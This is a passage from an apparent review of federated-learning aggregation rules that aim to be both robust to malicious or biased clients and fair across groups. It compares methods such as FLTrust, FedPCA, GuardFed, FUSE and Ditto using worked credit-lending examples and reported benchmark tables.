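Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *H-nobs*, combine q-fair learning with a simple robust rule. Every client sends its fairness-weighted gradient. The server discards the longest ones, a fraction $\beta$ of the total, and averages the rest. An attacker can therefore do only limited harm, because its update must be short enough to pass. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients are malicious and $\beta\ge\alpha$, the combined gradient $G$ satisfies

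$$\|G-\nabla H\|\;\le\;\frac{2\alpha}{1-\beta}\,\|\nabla H\|+\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\nabla H\|$$

where $\nabla H$ is the average gradient if everyone were honest and $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient. The proof needs no assumption that clients have similar data, which most robust rules require.

Zhou and colleagues show that the bound is tight with an example that also shows how the filter can fail. Three clients have honest gradients of 4, 5 and 6, which average 5. The second client turns malicious and sends −5.98. The server discards the longest gradient, which is the honest 6, and averages 4 and −5.98 to get −0.99, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The error is 5.99, just under the bound of 6.

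Their convergence theorems require fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious, and even then the guarantee is weak when honest clients differ a lot. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the server discards a fifth of the gradients, the general theorem guarantees only that the typical gradient shrinks to about twice the largest gap between an honest client's gradient and the average. The farm workers' bank would make that gap large, and fairness weighting could widen it by making the bank's gradient larger.

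Removing long gradients also removes some of those that fairness weighting had lengthened on purpose. Zhou and colleagues measured this with 20 clients and no attackers. In the first dataset, each client held only spam or only genuine emails. In the second, law-school records, each held records of only one sex. The figures are variances of accuracy between clients:

| | Ordinary training | q = 1, no filter | q = 1, filter 20% | q = 2, no filter | q = 2, filter 20% |
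|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 480 | 269 | 331 | 156 | 243 |
| Law school | 559 | 353 | 451 | 228 | 447 |

On the law-school records, the filter cost about half of the improvement in fairness at $q=1$ and two thirds at $q=2$.

The filter helped little against wrong labels, the attack that most resembles a client with bad records. When four of the 20 email clients flipped their labels, q-fair training reached 80.1% accuracy without the filter, 81.5% with it, and 87.9% with a trimmed mean. The filter did far better against attacks that sent very long gradients. With reversed gradients, for example, accuracy was 61.1% without the filter and 91.0% with it.

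*FUSE* explains why length is a poor guide here. With $q=1$, the server sees only the product of a client's loss and its update, so a client with a loss of 0.72 and an update of 0.10 sends 0.072, the same as a client with a loss of 0.36 and an update of 0.20. In the paper's tests, H-nobs was 94.9% accurate on handwritten digits without an attack, but 14.8% accurate when four attackers for every ten honest clients reversed their updates. This was probably because the reversed updates were not longer than the honest ones. *FUSE* solves the problem by checking updates against 20 correctly labelled examples of each class, so its server needs a trusted dataset.

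### Telling rare data from wrong labels

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, agree that a high loss is ambiguous and add a second measurement that doesn't use the labels. A neural network turns each record into a list of internal features before it makes a prediction. If the network understands a client's records, the features fall into well-separated clusters, roughly one per class. If the records are of an unfamiliar kind, the clusters run together. The *dispersion score* measures the separation:

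$$S_k=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_{k,j}\,\|\bar\mu_k-\tilde\mu_{k,j}\|^2}{C-1}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $n_{k,j}$ is the number of client $k$'s records in cluster $j$, $\tilde\mu_{k,j}$ is the centre of that cluster, and $\bar\mu_k$ is the average of all the client's features.

A client with common data and correct labels should have a low loss and a high dispersion score. A client with rare data should have a high loss and a low score, because the network has trouble separating its records. If a client has a high loss despite a high score, the network separates its records easily but its predictions don't match their labels, so the labels are probably wrong. Ideally, the farm workers' bank would have a high loss and a low score, while a bank with scrambled records would have a high loss and a high score.

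After ten rounds of FedAvg, each further round works as follows:

1. Each client measures its loss and dispersion score on the current global model and sends both numbers to the server.
2. The server fits a Gaussian mixture with three components to these pairs. It marks a group as mislabelled if its centre has a higher loss and a higher score than the line through the other two centres would suggest.
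3. Clients in the other two groups train as usual. Those in the marked group either sit out the round or train only on records for which the model is very confident, using the model's predictions as labels.
4. The server averages the models with weights proportional to $\hat N_k\, r_k\, e^{-qS_k}$, where $\hat N_k$ is the number of records used and $r_k$ is the estimated reliability of their labels.

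Because $S_k$ is a logarithm, halving the separation multiplies a client's weight by $2^q$. Wu and colleagues set $q$ to 3 for ordinary photographs, which makes the multiplier eight.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, brain scans and images of skin lesions. To create rare data, they added visual noise to the images of 10% of the clients for CIFAR-10 and 20% for the medical images. To create mislabelled clients, they randomly changed labels at clients with ordinary images. The table gives accuracy on clean or noisy test images, whichever was worse, in the tests where mislabelled clients had every label changed:

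| Images and share of mislabelled clients | FedAvg | q-FedAvg | H-nobs | FedPCA, dropping marked clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 20% | 64.0% | 65.7% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Brain scans, 10% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Skin lesions, 10% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 47.4% | 54.4% |

FedPCA did better than H-nobs on all three datasets, even though H-nobs was given the exact number of mislabelled clients and FedPCA had to infer it. In the photograph test, FedPCA gave at least 40% of the total weight to the five clients with rare data, which made up a tenth of the federation. It still led when one of those five was also mislabelled, scoring 78.3% against 72.9% for H-nobs.

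Most of FedPCA's gain in accuracy seems to come from its detection step. When Wu and colleagues added that step to q-FedAvg, accuracy on the photographs rose from 65.7% to 74.1%. Adding it to FedISM, an earlier fairness method, gave 81.7%, slightly more than FedPCA. A server could therefore combine the detection step with a different way of favouring rare clients.

Even when nobody's labels are wrong, at least one of the three centres is above the line through the other two, unless all three lie exactly on a line. A server set up to find a bad group could therefore mark a group of honest clients. The detection rule also relies on clients to report both numbers truthfully.

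FedPCA would probably not catch a prejudiced bank. In the main tests, mislabelled clients had at least half of their labels changed at random. In the first section's credit example, a bank that wrongly recorded 20 of its 40 creditworthy women as bad risks would have errors in only 10% of its 200 records, and those errors would follow a pattern that the model could learn. Once the model had learned it, the bank's loss would fall, and the bank would appear to the server to have ordinary data and reliable labels.

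## The case for trusted data, or for more than one model

Most of the rules described so far judge clients by their updates or by numbers the clients report, and either can be misleading. Some researchers conclude that the server needs its own reference data. Others question whether every client has to use the same model.

### FLTrust: comparing clients with the server

In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue that robust rules fail because any client could be malicious, which leaves the server with no sound baseline for comparison. Their server collects a small, clean *root dataset*. Fewer than 100 examples can be enough, so people can label them by hand. To build such a dataset for next-word prediction, Google had employees type on its phone keyboard.

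In each round the server trains the global model on the root data, as a client would, and obtains its own update $u_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_k=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{u_k\cdot u_0}{\|u_k\|\,\|u_0\|}\right)$$

The server then rescales the clients' updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. It leaves its own update out of the average because the root dataset is small and may not resemble the clients' data.

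When 60% of the clients were malicious and colluding, FLTrust misclassified 4% of handwritten digits, the same as FedAvg without an attack. A theorem about FLTrust holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that every client's data and the root data come from the same distribution, which is not true of the farm workers' bank.

Suppose a credit model has three parameters, and the root data come from ordinary applicants with fair records:

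| | Time in job | Debt | Sex | Cosine | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | +0.08 | −0.06 | 0 | | |
| Ordinary bank | +0.06 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Prejudiced bank | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Farm workers' bank | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |

The prejudiced bank keeps most of its influence because the score covers the whole update and only one parameter is wrong. In Chang and Shokri's income model, the sex attribute accounted for only 6% of the first layer's parameters, so prejudice could be even harder to notice. The farm workers' bank loses all its influence even though its records are sound.

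### Scoring clients on the server's own records

If the root data record people's groups, the server can measure fairness directly. *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) proposes a central validation set for this purpose, so that the server can audit clients on any sensitive attribute the set records. Its method, FedVal, is different from the method of the same name in *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023).

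Valadi and colleagues' server measures each client's loss on every class of a balanced validation set. Client $i$ receives the score

$$S_i=\sum_{c}\left[\max\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\bar L_c}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_c-L_{c,i})}{D_c}+3s_1\right]$$

where $L_{c,i}$ is the client's loss on class $c$, $\bar L_c$ is the average over clients, $\bar L$ is the average over the whole set, and $D_c$ measures how much losses on that class vary. With $s_1=s_2=3$, an average client scores 9 for each class. A client whose loss is lower by $D_c$ gains another 3. If the class is one the models handle badly, with a loss 1.5 times the overall average, the same client gains about 10. A client that knows something the others lack therefore gets extra weight, provided the validation set includes examples of it.

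The sum can also include demographic groups. In experiments, Valadi and colleagues raised recall (the true positive rate) for under-represented groups from 19% to 50%, and their method withstood attacks by 80% of the participating clients. They also argue that attackers can get past FLTrust by changing a few key parameters.

### GuardFed: one score for direction and fairness

*GuardFed* combines FLTrust's score with a fairness test. The server measures the absolute EOD of each client's model, $E_k$, on its own data and computes

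$$\mathrm{Trust}_k=T_k\,e^{-\tau E_k}$$

It takes an unweighted average of the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold and drops the rest. The direction score $T_k$ compares each client with a reference model that the server trains on records reweighted so that sex or race no longer predicts the recorded outcome.

With $\tau=5$, a client with a direction score of 0.9 and an EOD of 0.05 gets a trust of 0.70. If its EOD were 0.30, its trust would be 0.20. With $\tau=50$, even the fairer client would get only 0.07, so a fixed threshold could exclude almost every client. In one test with $\tau=50$ and attackers present, the model broke down completely.

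The main tests used Adult and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records for predicting reoffending. The server held 1% of the training data and generated synthetic records equal to another 4%. A fifth of the clients in each round were malicious. In the COMPAS results below, the first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is the EOD by race. All the rules also reweighted records to reduce bias:

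| Rule | No attack | Attackers swap race labels | Some swap labels, others damage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.5% / 0.152 | 64.9% / 0.409 | 54.6% / 0.034 |
| Median | 65.7% / 0.194 | 65.4% / 0.139 | 65.3% / 0.258 |
| FLTrust | 64.6% / 0.200 | 63.6% / 0.196 | 63.2% / 0.217 |
| FairGuard | 65.5% / 0.144 | 65.3% / 0.116 | 54.3% / 0.040 |
| GuardFed | 66.1% / 0.047 | 65.2% / 0.004 | 65.8% / 0.055 |

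The low EODs of FedAvg and FairGuard in the last column mean little, because a model barely better than random guessing performs about equally badly for every group. GuardFed was both accurate and fair in all three tests. Its EOD was lower under the label-swapping attack than with no attack, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

The results on Adult were more mixed. Under the combined attack with evenly divided records, the median had a lower EOD (0.020) than GuardFed (0.051). FLTrust did much worse, with an EOD of 0.274 even without an attack, compared with 0.018 for FedAvg. A server that uses its reference only to check the direction of updates can therefore produce a less fair model than a server with no reference.

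The tests provide little evidence about clients as unusual as the farm workers' bank. *GuardFed* divides records using a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter makes clients more different. It describes a value of 5 as highly uneven, though *FedVal* used 0.4 and *FUSE* used 1. The bank would probably also fare badly under the formula, because if its update points away from the server's, $T_k$ is zero and the bank gets no trust even if its model is perfectly fair.

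### Choosing weights by the model they produce

A server could instead look for a combination of clients that produces an accurate and fair model. Wu, Curtis and Robinson do this in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, for the case where clients contact the server only once. Each client sends a processed or synthetic "proxy" dataset instead of an update, so the server can train the model itself.

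The method is *bilevel*, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the clients' proxy data using a given set of weights $a_k$. The outer problem adjusts the weights to make that model do well on root data:

$$\min_{a}\;L_{\text{root}}(\theta(a),a)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,C_{\text{root}}(\theta(a),a)^2\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(a)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_k a_kL_k(\theta)$$

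The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. $L_{\text{root}}$ is the loss on the root data. $C_{\text{root}}$ measures how strongly group membership is associated with a score on the favourable side of the decision boundary, and it stands in for the parity gap because it is easier to optimise. Another version of $C_{\text{root}}$, used for the EOD, includes only people with a favourable outcome.

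The server starts with equal weights, trains the model, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the trained model and its results on the root data. It adjusts the weights and repeats this 2,000 times, raising the fairness penalty $\rho$ along the way.

The experiments used law-school records, to predict who passes the bar exam, and Dutch census records, to predict who has a prestigious job. Five clients each held a random fifth. The reliable ones sent data processed to remove bias, while the unreliable ones, chosen because their data were the least fair, sent their records unprocessed. The root data were 0.5% of each client's training records, which comes to about 17 people per client for the law schools and 48 for the Dutch census. The table compares training on everyone's data with the bilevel method:

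| Measure | 20% unreliable | 40% unreliable | 60% unreliable | Accuracy at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, parity gap by race | 0.147 → 0.037 | 0.225 → 0.038 | 0.313 → 0.040 | 88.6% → 84.7% |
| Law school, EOD by race | 0.113 → 0.012 | 0.160 → 0.017 | 0.221 → 0.026 | 88.6% → 81.5% |
| Dutch census, parity gap by sex | 0.080 → 0.052 | 0.112 → 0.053 | 0.139 → 0.044 | 77.8% → 76.8% |

The method worked about as well when most clients were unreliable as when few were. In a simpler version of the test, where the reliable clients all sent the same fair dataset, it gave every unreliable client a weight of zero. The method's advantage depended on the fairness penalty. Without the penalty ($\rho=0$), the law-school EOD at 60% was 0.315, worse than the 0.221 from using everybody's data. Like FLTrust's result on Adult, this suggests that trusted data don't make a model fair unless the server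 uses them to measure fairness.

The unreliable clients in these tests failed to correct their data but didn't falsify anything. Wu, Curtis and Robinson measured results only on the reliable clients' test records, so when 60% of clients were unreliable, they left out the people at three of the five. Because the records were divided at random, no client resembled the farm workers' bank.

If the server gives such a bank no weight, it also stops checking how well the model works for that bank's customers, because the formula applies the weights to the root records as well as to the proxy data. The method also needs root data from each client's own distribution, which the paper acknowledges may be impossible to obtain. Clients that joined a federation to avoid sharing data may not want to hand over even 17 records.

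### FUSE: does an update look like a mixture of known classes?

*FUSE* addresses the problem left by H-nobs, whose server can't tell whether an update is long because fairness weighting enlarged it or because an attacker did. *FUSE* relies on the idea that a client's update is a mixture of the updates that each class of record would produce. The server has 20 labelled examples of each class, and each round proceeds as follows:

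1. The server uses its examples to compute a reference update for each class.
2. For each client, it finds the combination of reference updates that comes closest to the client's update, without using negative amounts.
3. It rejects clients whose amounts add up to more than 2.5 times the median total.
4. It then rejects the updates that fit worst, until it has rejected as many clients as it expects to be malicious.
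5. It adds up the remaining updates and uses the estimated losses to keep the step from becoming too large.

For example, suppose the reference update is (1, 0, 0) for borrowers who repaid and (0, 1, 0) for those who defaulted. A client with 70% of its loans repaid, a loss of 2 and $q=1$ sends (1.4, 0.6, 0). The server recovers amounts of 1.4 and 0.6, which fit the update exactly and add up to the client's loss. If an attacker makes the update five times as long, the total rises to 10. If the attacker reverses the update, no positive mixture of the reference updates fits it.

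The main experiments combined ten honest clients with four malicious ones and tried seven attacks. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under whichever attack did most damage:

| Task | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | FUSE, no attack | FUSE, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 81.3% | 43.8% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% | 88.5% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
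| Letters and digits | 71.3% | 61.2% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| News articles | 83.9% | 64.3% | 82.3% | 77.8% |

*FUSE* also reports that the method rejected fewer of the high-loss honest clients than H-nobs. The method needed little trusted data. On handwritten digits, worst-case accuracy was 90.3% with one example of each class, 92.4% with 20 and 92.8% with 50.

An attacker who knows the method can design an update that looks like a plausible mixture. On the photographs, one such attack cut accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. For images, the server also checks only the network's last layer. Training collapsed when attackers made that layer look like an honest client's and reversed the others. A biased client's update could pass the check in the same way, since the parameters for sex in Chang and Shokri's model were in the first layer.

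FUSE doesn't measure group fairness. In the example above, if a prejudiced bank sent the update (1.4, 0.6, 0.2), less than 2% of the update's squared length would be unexplained. The method also assumes that each class looks the same at every client, but borrowers who repay at the farm workers' bank don't look like borrowers who repay elsewhere. It still requires an honest majority, even though it has trusted data.

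### Substitutes for real records

GuardFed generates its synthetic records with a *Gaussian copula*, a method for imitating a table of data. The server transforms each column of its real sample to follow a bell curve, calculates the correlations between the columns, draws new rows with the same correlations, and converts them back to the original scales. In the tests, accuracy and fairness both improved as the server's dataset grew from 1% to 10% of the size of the training data. Under the combined attack on Adult, the EOD fell from about 0.07 to 0.01 as the dataset grew from 4% to 10%.

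Synthetic rows may help the server train a steadier reference model, but they add no new information about people. In the earlier example, the server had data on 500 applicants, only 20 of whom belonged to the group at issue and would repay. Adding four synthetic people for each real one would bring the 20 up to 100, and the apparent margin of error on their true positive rate would shrink from 0.20 to 0.09. The real uncertainty would still be about 0.20, because the estimate would still rest on the same 20 people.

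A copula also has only one correlation for each pair of columns, so if time in the job predicts repayment for most applicants but not for farm workers, the synthetic records will blur the two patterns together. If the sample contains no farm workers, the synthetic data won't contain any either.

*FairGuard* (Sheng, Yang and Bao, 2025) needs no real records. According to *GuardFed*, the server runs the clients' models on randomly generated inputs and clusters the results. In the COMPAS tests above, this worked fairly well against swapped race labels, with an EOD of 0.116 compared with 0.409 under FedAvg. But FairGuard couldn't protect accuracy, which fell to 54.3% under the combined attack.

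Random inputs have no correct answers, which may explain this failure. The server can compare how often a model approves random men and random women, but it can't calculate a true positive rate or check whether the model is accurate. It may also test applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, the random data won't include it, so the server can't compare men and women.

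*GuardFed* also tried using FairGuard to select clients and FLTrust to weight them. On COMPAS under the combined attack, the resulting model was accurate but had an EOD of 0.239, so adding an accuracy check to a fairness check did not make the model both accurate and fair.

### Whose records, and whose prejudices

The choice of root data can decide which banks the server trusts. The table below shows the FLTrust scores from the earlier example, recalculated with two other root datasets. In one, half of the applicants are farm workers, so the server's update becomes (0, −0.06, 0). In the other, the root records are prejudiced and the server's update is (+0.08, −0.06, +0.05).

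| | Ordinary applicants | Half farm workers | Prejudiced records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Prejudiced bank | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Farm workers' bank | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the root data reflect the same prejudice as one bank's data, the server trusts the prejudiced bank most. Someone therefore has to decide which customers the root data should represent and whose version of the outcomes to accept. If Google's employees type differently from most phone users, a root dataset of their messages will favour clients whose users type as they do.

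Measuring fairness on prejudiced records may not help. In the earlier example, where the records marked 20 of the 40 creditworthy women as bad risks, the prejudiced model had an EOD of zero on those records. A fair model that approved 90% of everyone who would repay would also have an EOD of about zero, so GuardFed's fairness test couldn't distinguish the two. A parity test could detect the difference, because the fair model would approve 36 of the women and the prejudiced one only 18.

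GuardFed's reweighting would only partly repair the reference model. It would count the 20 women with good records twice and reduce the weight of other women, so that sex no longer predicted the recorded outcome. It would not correct the outcomes of the 20 women whose records are wrong, so the model would still learn that people like them are bad risks.

The bilevel tests provide some indirect evidence about biased references. Their root data came from the clients' records before any processing to remove bias, and included records from the least fair clients, but the method still narrowed the gaps. This is encouraging for parity, which doesn't depend on whether the recorded outcomes are right. The EOD results are harder to interpret because the test records would contain the same errors as the root records.

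Other experiments tested trusted data that didn't match the clients' data, rather than trusted data that were prejudiced. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root data don't differ too much from the overall training data. *FUSE* kept its trusted photographs clean while recolouring, rotating or corrupting the clients' photographs. Under one moderate corruption, accuracy was 51.8% without an attack and 51.0% under the worst attack, so the mismatch hardly weakened the defence. But rotating a photograph doesn't change its correct label. The mismatch for farm workers is harder to handle because the relationship between time in the job and repayment is itself different for them.

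No test of GuardFed, FUSE or the bilevel method used deliberately biased root labels. The tests therefore don't show whether these methods would work for a server whose only reference data is a file of old loan decisions, which may be biased.

### Ditto: a personal model for each client

Deciding which updates to keep is hard partly because all clients must use the resulting model. *Ditto* (2021), by Shengyuan Hu and three of the four researchers behind q-FFL, reduces this difficulty by giving each client its own model.

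The clients still train a shared model $w^*$. Each client $k$ also trains a personal model $v_k$, which it keeps, by minimising

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k-w^*\|^2$$

The first term is the loss on the client's own records, and the second penalizes moving away from the shared model. At $\lambda=0$ each client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows the personal models approach the shared one. The server can build the shared model with any aggregation rule, including a median.

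A cautious rule now does less harm to an honest minority. Even if the server leaves the farm workers' bank out of the shared model, the bank can still adapt its personal model to its customers. Honest clients also have some protection if attackers damage the shared model, because training on their own records moves their personal models away from it. The server no longer has to determine why an update is unusual before anyone can benefit from it.

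The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Suppose a single parameter has the loss $\tfrac12(v-c)^2$, where $c$ is the value that fits the client's records best. The personal value is then $(c+\lambda w^*)/(1+\lambda)$. The table applies this to three banks from earlier examples:

| λ | Farm workers' bank: time in job (own 0.20, shared 0.56) | Unbiased bank: sex (own 0, shared 0.37) | Prejudiced bank: sex (own 0.90, shared 0.10) |
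|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

A small $\lambda$ works well for the farm workers' bank and protects the unbiased bank from a biased shared model. But women who apply to the prejudiced bank still face almost all of its prejudice. They would be better off with a large $\lambda$ and a fair shared model. Ditto aims at client fairness and robustness, and a prejudiced bank can be satisfied with a model that agrees with its own records.

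### Where personal models fall short

A personal model can inherit bias from whatever the clients share. In the main security test in *Fairis*, the clients shared only two layers of a network. The honest clients' models on Taiwan Credit became fairer when the attacker's updates carried less weight, which suggests that some of the damage came through the shared layers.

The experiments in *FUSE* included Ditto, without any trusted data. The results on CIFAR-10 are below, with overall accuracy first and the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients second:

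| Attack | Ditto | FUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% / 68.9% | 82.3% / 73.9% |
| Reversed updates | 75.1% / 24.6% | 79.3% / 70.2% |
| Updates five times too long | 75.5% / 63.5% | 81.1% / 72.7% |
| Random noise | 15.6% / 5.3% | 82.3% / 73.9% |

Ditto performed fairly well under some attacks but not under random noise, probably because the noise ruined the shared model and the penalty kept personal models close to it. When attackers reversed their updates, Ditto's overall accuracy remained decent, but accuracy for the worst-served clients was very low. Plain q-fair training, which uses one model for everyone, reached 66.9% accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients under the same attack. A more robust rule for the shared model might have helped Ditto.

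Clients with few records depend most on the shared model. In a simple case, each client estimates one number from $n$ records, each record has random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the true values vary between clients with variance $\tau^2$ around a known centre. The best setting is then

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.04$, a bank with 2,500 records should use $\lambda=0.01$ and almost ignore the shared model, while a bank with 25 records should use $\lambda=1$ and weight the shared model and its own data equally. If the small bank serves farm workers, half of its model comes from customers unlike its own. A smaller $\lambda$ would make it rely on 25 people, and it has too few records to test which choice is better.

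Personal models also make fairness harder to audit. Auditing a thousand personal credit models takes a thousand good tests instead of the one needed for a shared model, and most clients will have too few people in each group to measure an EOD.

Some uses require a single model. Banks may want a credit score that means the same thing wherever a person applies, or a regulator may approve one fixed version of a medical model. With personal models, two banks can give the same applicant different scores. A hospital that has just joined and has no labelled records yet cannot personalise a model, so it must start from the shared one.

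## Does a biased update look different from the others?

Discarding outlying updates removes bias only if bias moves an update away from the others. The case for robust aggregation depends on the assumption that it does, while *Fairis* weights clients by fairness partly because that assumption may not hold. Whether a biased update stands out seems to depend mainly on how much the honest updates differ from one another.

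### How much bias adds to the distance

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and in each one an honest update typically differs from the average by 0.01 in either direction. Squared differences add up across parameters, so an honest update lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01^2}=1.00$ from the average. A biased update has the same random differences plus an extra shift of size $\delta$ in $s$ of the parameters. Its distance is about

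$$D=\sqrt{1+s\,\delta^2}$$

| Parameters shifted | Shift in each | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 600 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| 600 | 0.03 | 1.24 |

The 600 parameters are 6% of the model, about the share of the first layer that applied to sex in Chang and Shokri's income model.

A biased update can have a large effect even if it lies only 5% farther out than an honest one, as in the second row. If the ten parameters in that row all lower women's scores and their effects add up, the scores fall by 1. In a standard logistic model, that lowers a 50% chance of approval to 27%.

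If honest updates differed only by independent random noise, nearly all their distances would fall between 0.98 and 1.02, and the server could spot every biased update in the table. Real clients hold different kinds and amounts of data, so their distances vary much more. If a quarter of the distances are below 0.9 and a quarter are above 1.1, the quartile filter accepts anything up to 1.4, which includes every biased update in the table. The variety among honest clients hides the bias more than the number of parameters does.

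The coordinate-wise median has a different weakness, which is that it can't distinguish a small shift in many parameters from the usual differences between honest clients. When those differences are about 0.01 per parameter, the median largely filters out a shift of 0.10 in each of ten parameters, but not a shift of 0.01 in each of 600.

### An attacker that trains for unfairness

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who made clients biased on purpose. In the attack by Kasyap and colleagues, a malicious client tries to widen the gap between groups without hurting accuracy. They divided each of five datasets at random among ten clients, one or two of them malicious, and averaged ten runs. They tested seven aggregation methods, including Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best-scoring updates. The table gives the demographic-parity gap without an attack and with two attackers:

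| Rule | Adult | Law | Default | Bank | KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 → 0.498 | 0.003 → 0.077 | 0.108 → 0.201 | 0.099 → 0.135 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Krum | 0.267 → 0.389 | 0.021 → 0.019 | 0.023 → 0.056 | 0.102 → 0.110 | 0.141 → 0.188 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 → 0.390 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 0.107 → 0.146 | 0.122 → 0.133 | 0.168 → 0.180 |
| Median | 0.387 → 0.425 | 0.002 → 0.058 | 0.091 → 0.160 | 0.100 → 0.117 | 0.162 → 0.195 |
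| Trimmed mean | 0.375 → 0.432 | 0.002 → 0.061 | 0.110 → 0.185 | 0.090 → 0.121 | 0.166 → 0.181 |
| FairFed | 0.368 → 0.498 | 0.003 → 0.077 | 0.106 → 0.213 | 0.099 → 0.137 | 0.149 → 0.197 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 → 0.084 | 0.010 → 0.049 | 0.005 → 0.090 | 0.008 → 0.065 | 0.001 → 0.014 |

Accuracy gave little warning. On Adult under FedAvg it was 70.8% without an attack and 71.3% with two attackers.

Kasyap and colleagues' results suggest that distance can help identify biased updates, although they conclude that robust rules can't detect the attack. On every dataset, the gap rose 58% to 72% less under Multi-Krum than under FedAvg. Multi-Krum uses only distances, so the biased updates were probably far enough from the others to lose influence in many rounds. Krum held the gap at about 0.02 on the Law data, although its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. On Adult, however, the gap rose almost as much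 under Krum as under FedAvg.

Dividing the data at random helps the filters, because it makes honest updates alike. Kasyap and colleagues also divided records by attribute, so that clients held records of different kinds of people. With one attacker, the gap rose from 0.314 to 0.591 under FedAvg but only from 0.329 to 0.371 under Multi-Krum. With two, it reached at least 0.946 under every robust rule, so the model's outputs depended almost entirely on group. The median provably stays within the range of the honest clients' values, but that range is wide when honest clients differ a lot. The attack was no longer subtle, though, because any test of the finished model would have shown that accuracy had fallen to around 50%.

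Some of that damage may have come from losing the malicious clients' honest data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, separated the two effects by comparing attacked runs with runs in which the attacking hospital did not take part. In one test, the attacker was one of six centres and held 53% of the skin-lesion images. Under robust rules that ignore client size, losing its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8. Kasyap and colleagues did not make this comparison. Losing one client in ten has little effect when the data are divided at random, but it could have a large effect when they are divided by attribute.

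### Why FairTrade did so much better than FairFed

With one attacker on Adult, the parity gap was 0.442 under FairFed and 0.049 under FairTrade. The data was divided randomly among the clients, so their fairness scores were nearly the same and FairFed had little basis for distinguishing between them. Without an attack, FairFed's gap was also almost identical to FedAvg's, which suggests that the clients were not using the local debiasing that FairFed depends on.

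FairTrade has clients correct for bias while they train, which explains its low starting gap of 0.020 on Adult. But on all five datasets, two attackers raised the gap more under FairTrade than under Multi-Krum. On the Law data, where there was little bias to remove, FairTrade ended with a larger gap than either Krum or Multi-Krum.

The two methods seem to serve different purposes, since FairTrade reduces the bias of honest clients and Multi-Krum limits the influence of malicious ones. Using both might work better than using either alone, but Kasyap and colleagues did not test the combination.

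The study's headline figure, an increase in bias of up to 90% with a single attacker, also comes from FairTrade, whose gap on KDD rose from 0.001 to 0.010. Kasyap and colleagues get 90% by dividing the increase by the final gap. FairTrade's model was still the fairest in that test. The same calculation gives only 16% for FedAvg on Adult with one attacker, where the gap rose from 0.371 to 0.443.

### An attacker that stays close to honest updates

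The attacker studied by Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, wants the model to serve one group well and another badly, and also tries to keep its update close to an honest one. They used CelebA photographs divided among 100 clients, Adult records among 40, and UTK Faces, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, among 20. Each participating client had a 20% chance of being malicious on Adult and UTK Faces. For CelebA, the paper gives the chance as 10% in one place and 30% in another. The table shows results without and with the attack:

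| Dataset and attribute | EOD, FedAvg | Accuracy, FedAvg | EOD, q-FFL | EOD, FairFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex | 0.23 → 0.41 | 91% → 88% | 0.19 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.31 |
| Adult, race | 0.25 → 0.41 | 83% → 80% | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| UTK Faces, race | 0.24 → 0.38 | 87% → 84% | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.17 → 0.28 |

The fairness methods lowered the EOD, but with the attack it was still higher than under plain FedAvg without one.

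Meerza and Liu tested four robust methods on CelebA. SparseFed, which limits the size of updates, left the EOD above 0.35. LoMar compares each update with its neighbours, and FLDetector checks whether a client's update matches the server's prediction. Both failed to detect the attack. Krum sometimes rejected the malicious updates, but the EOD still exceeded 0.3 in most cases. Whenever Krum picks a malicious update, the attacker has full control of that round. In a test where every participant was malicious for just one round, the unfairness persisted long after the attackers had gone.

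An attacker could do only limited harm without being noticed. When Meerza and Liu made the attack stronger on CelebA, the EOD rose from 0.41 to 0.47, but accuracy fell from 88% to 76%.

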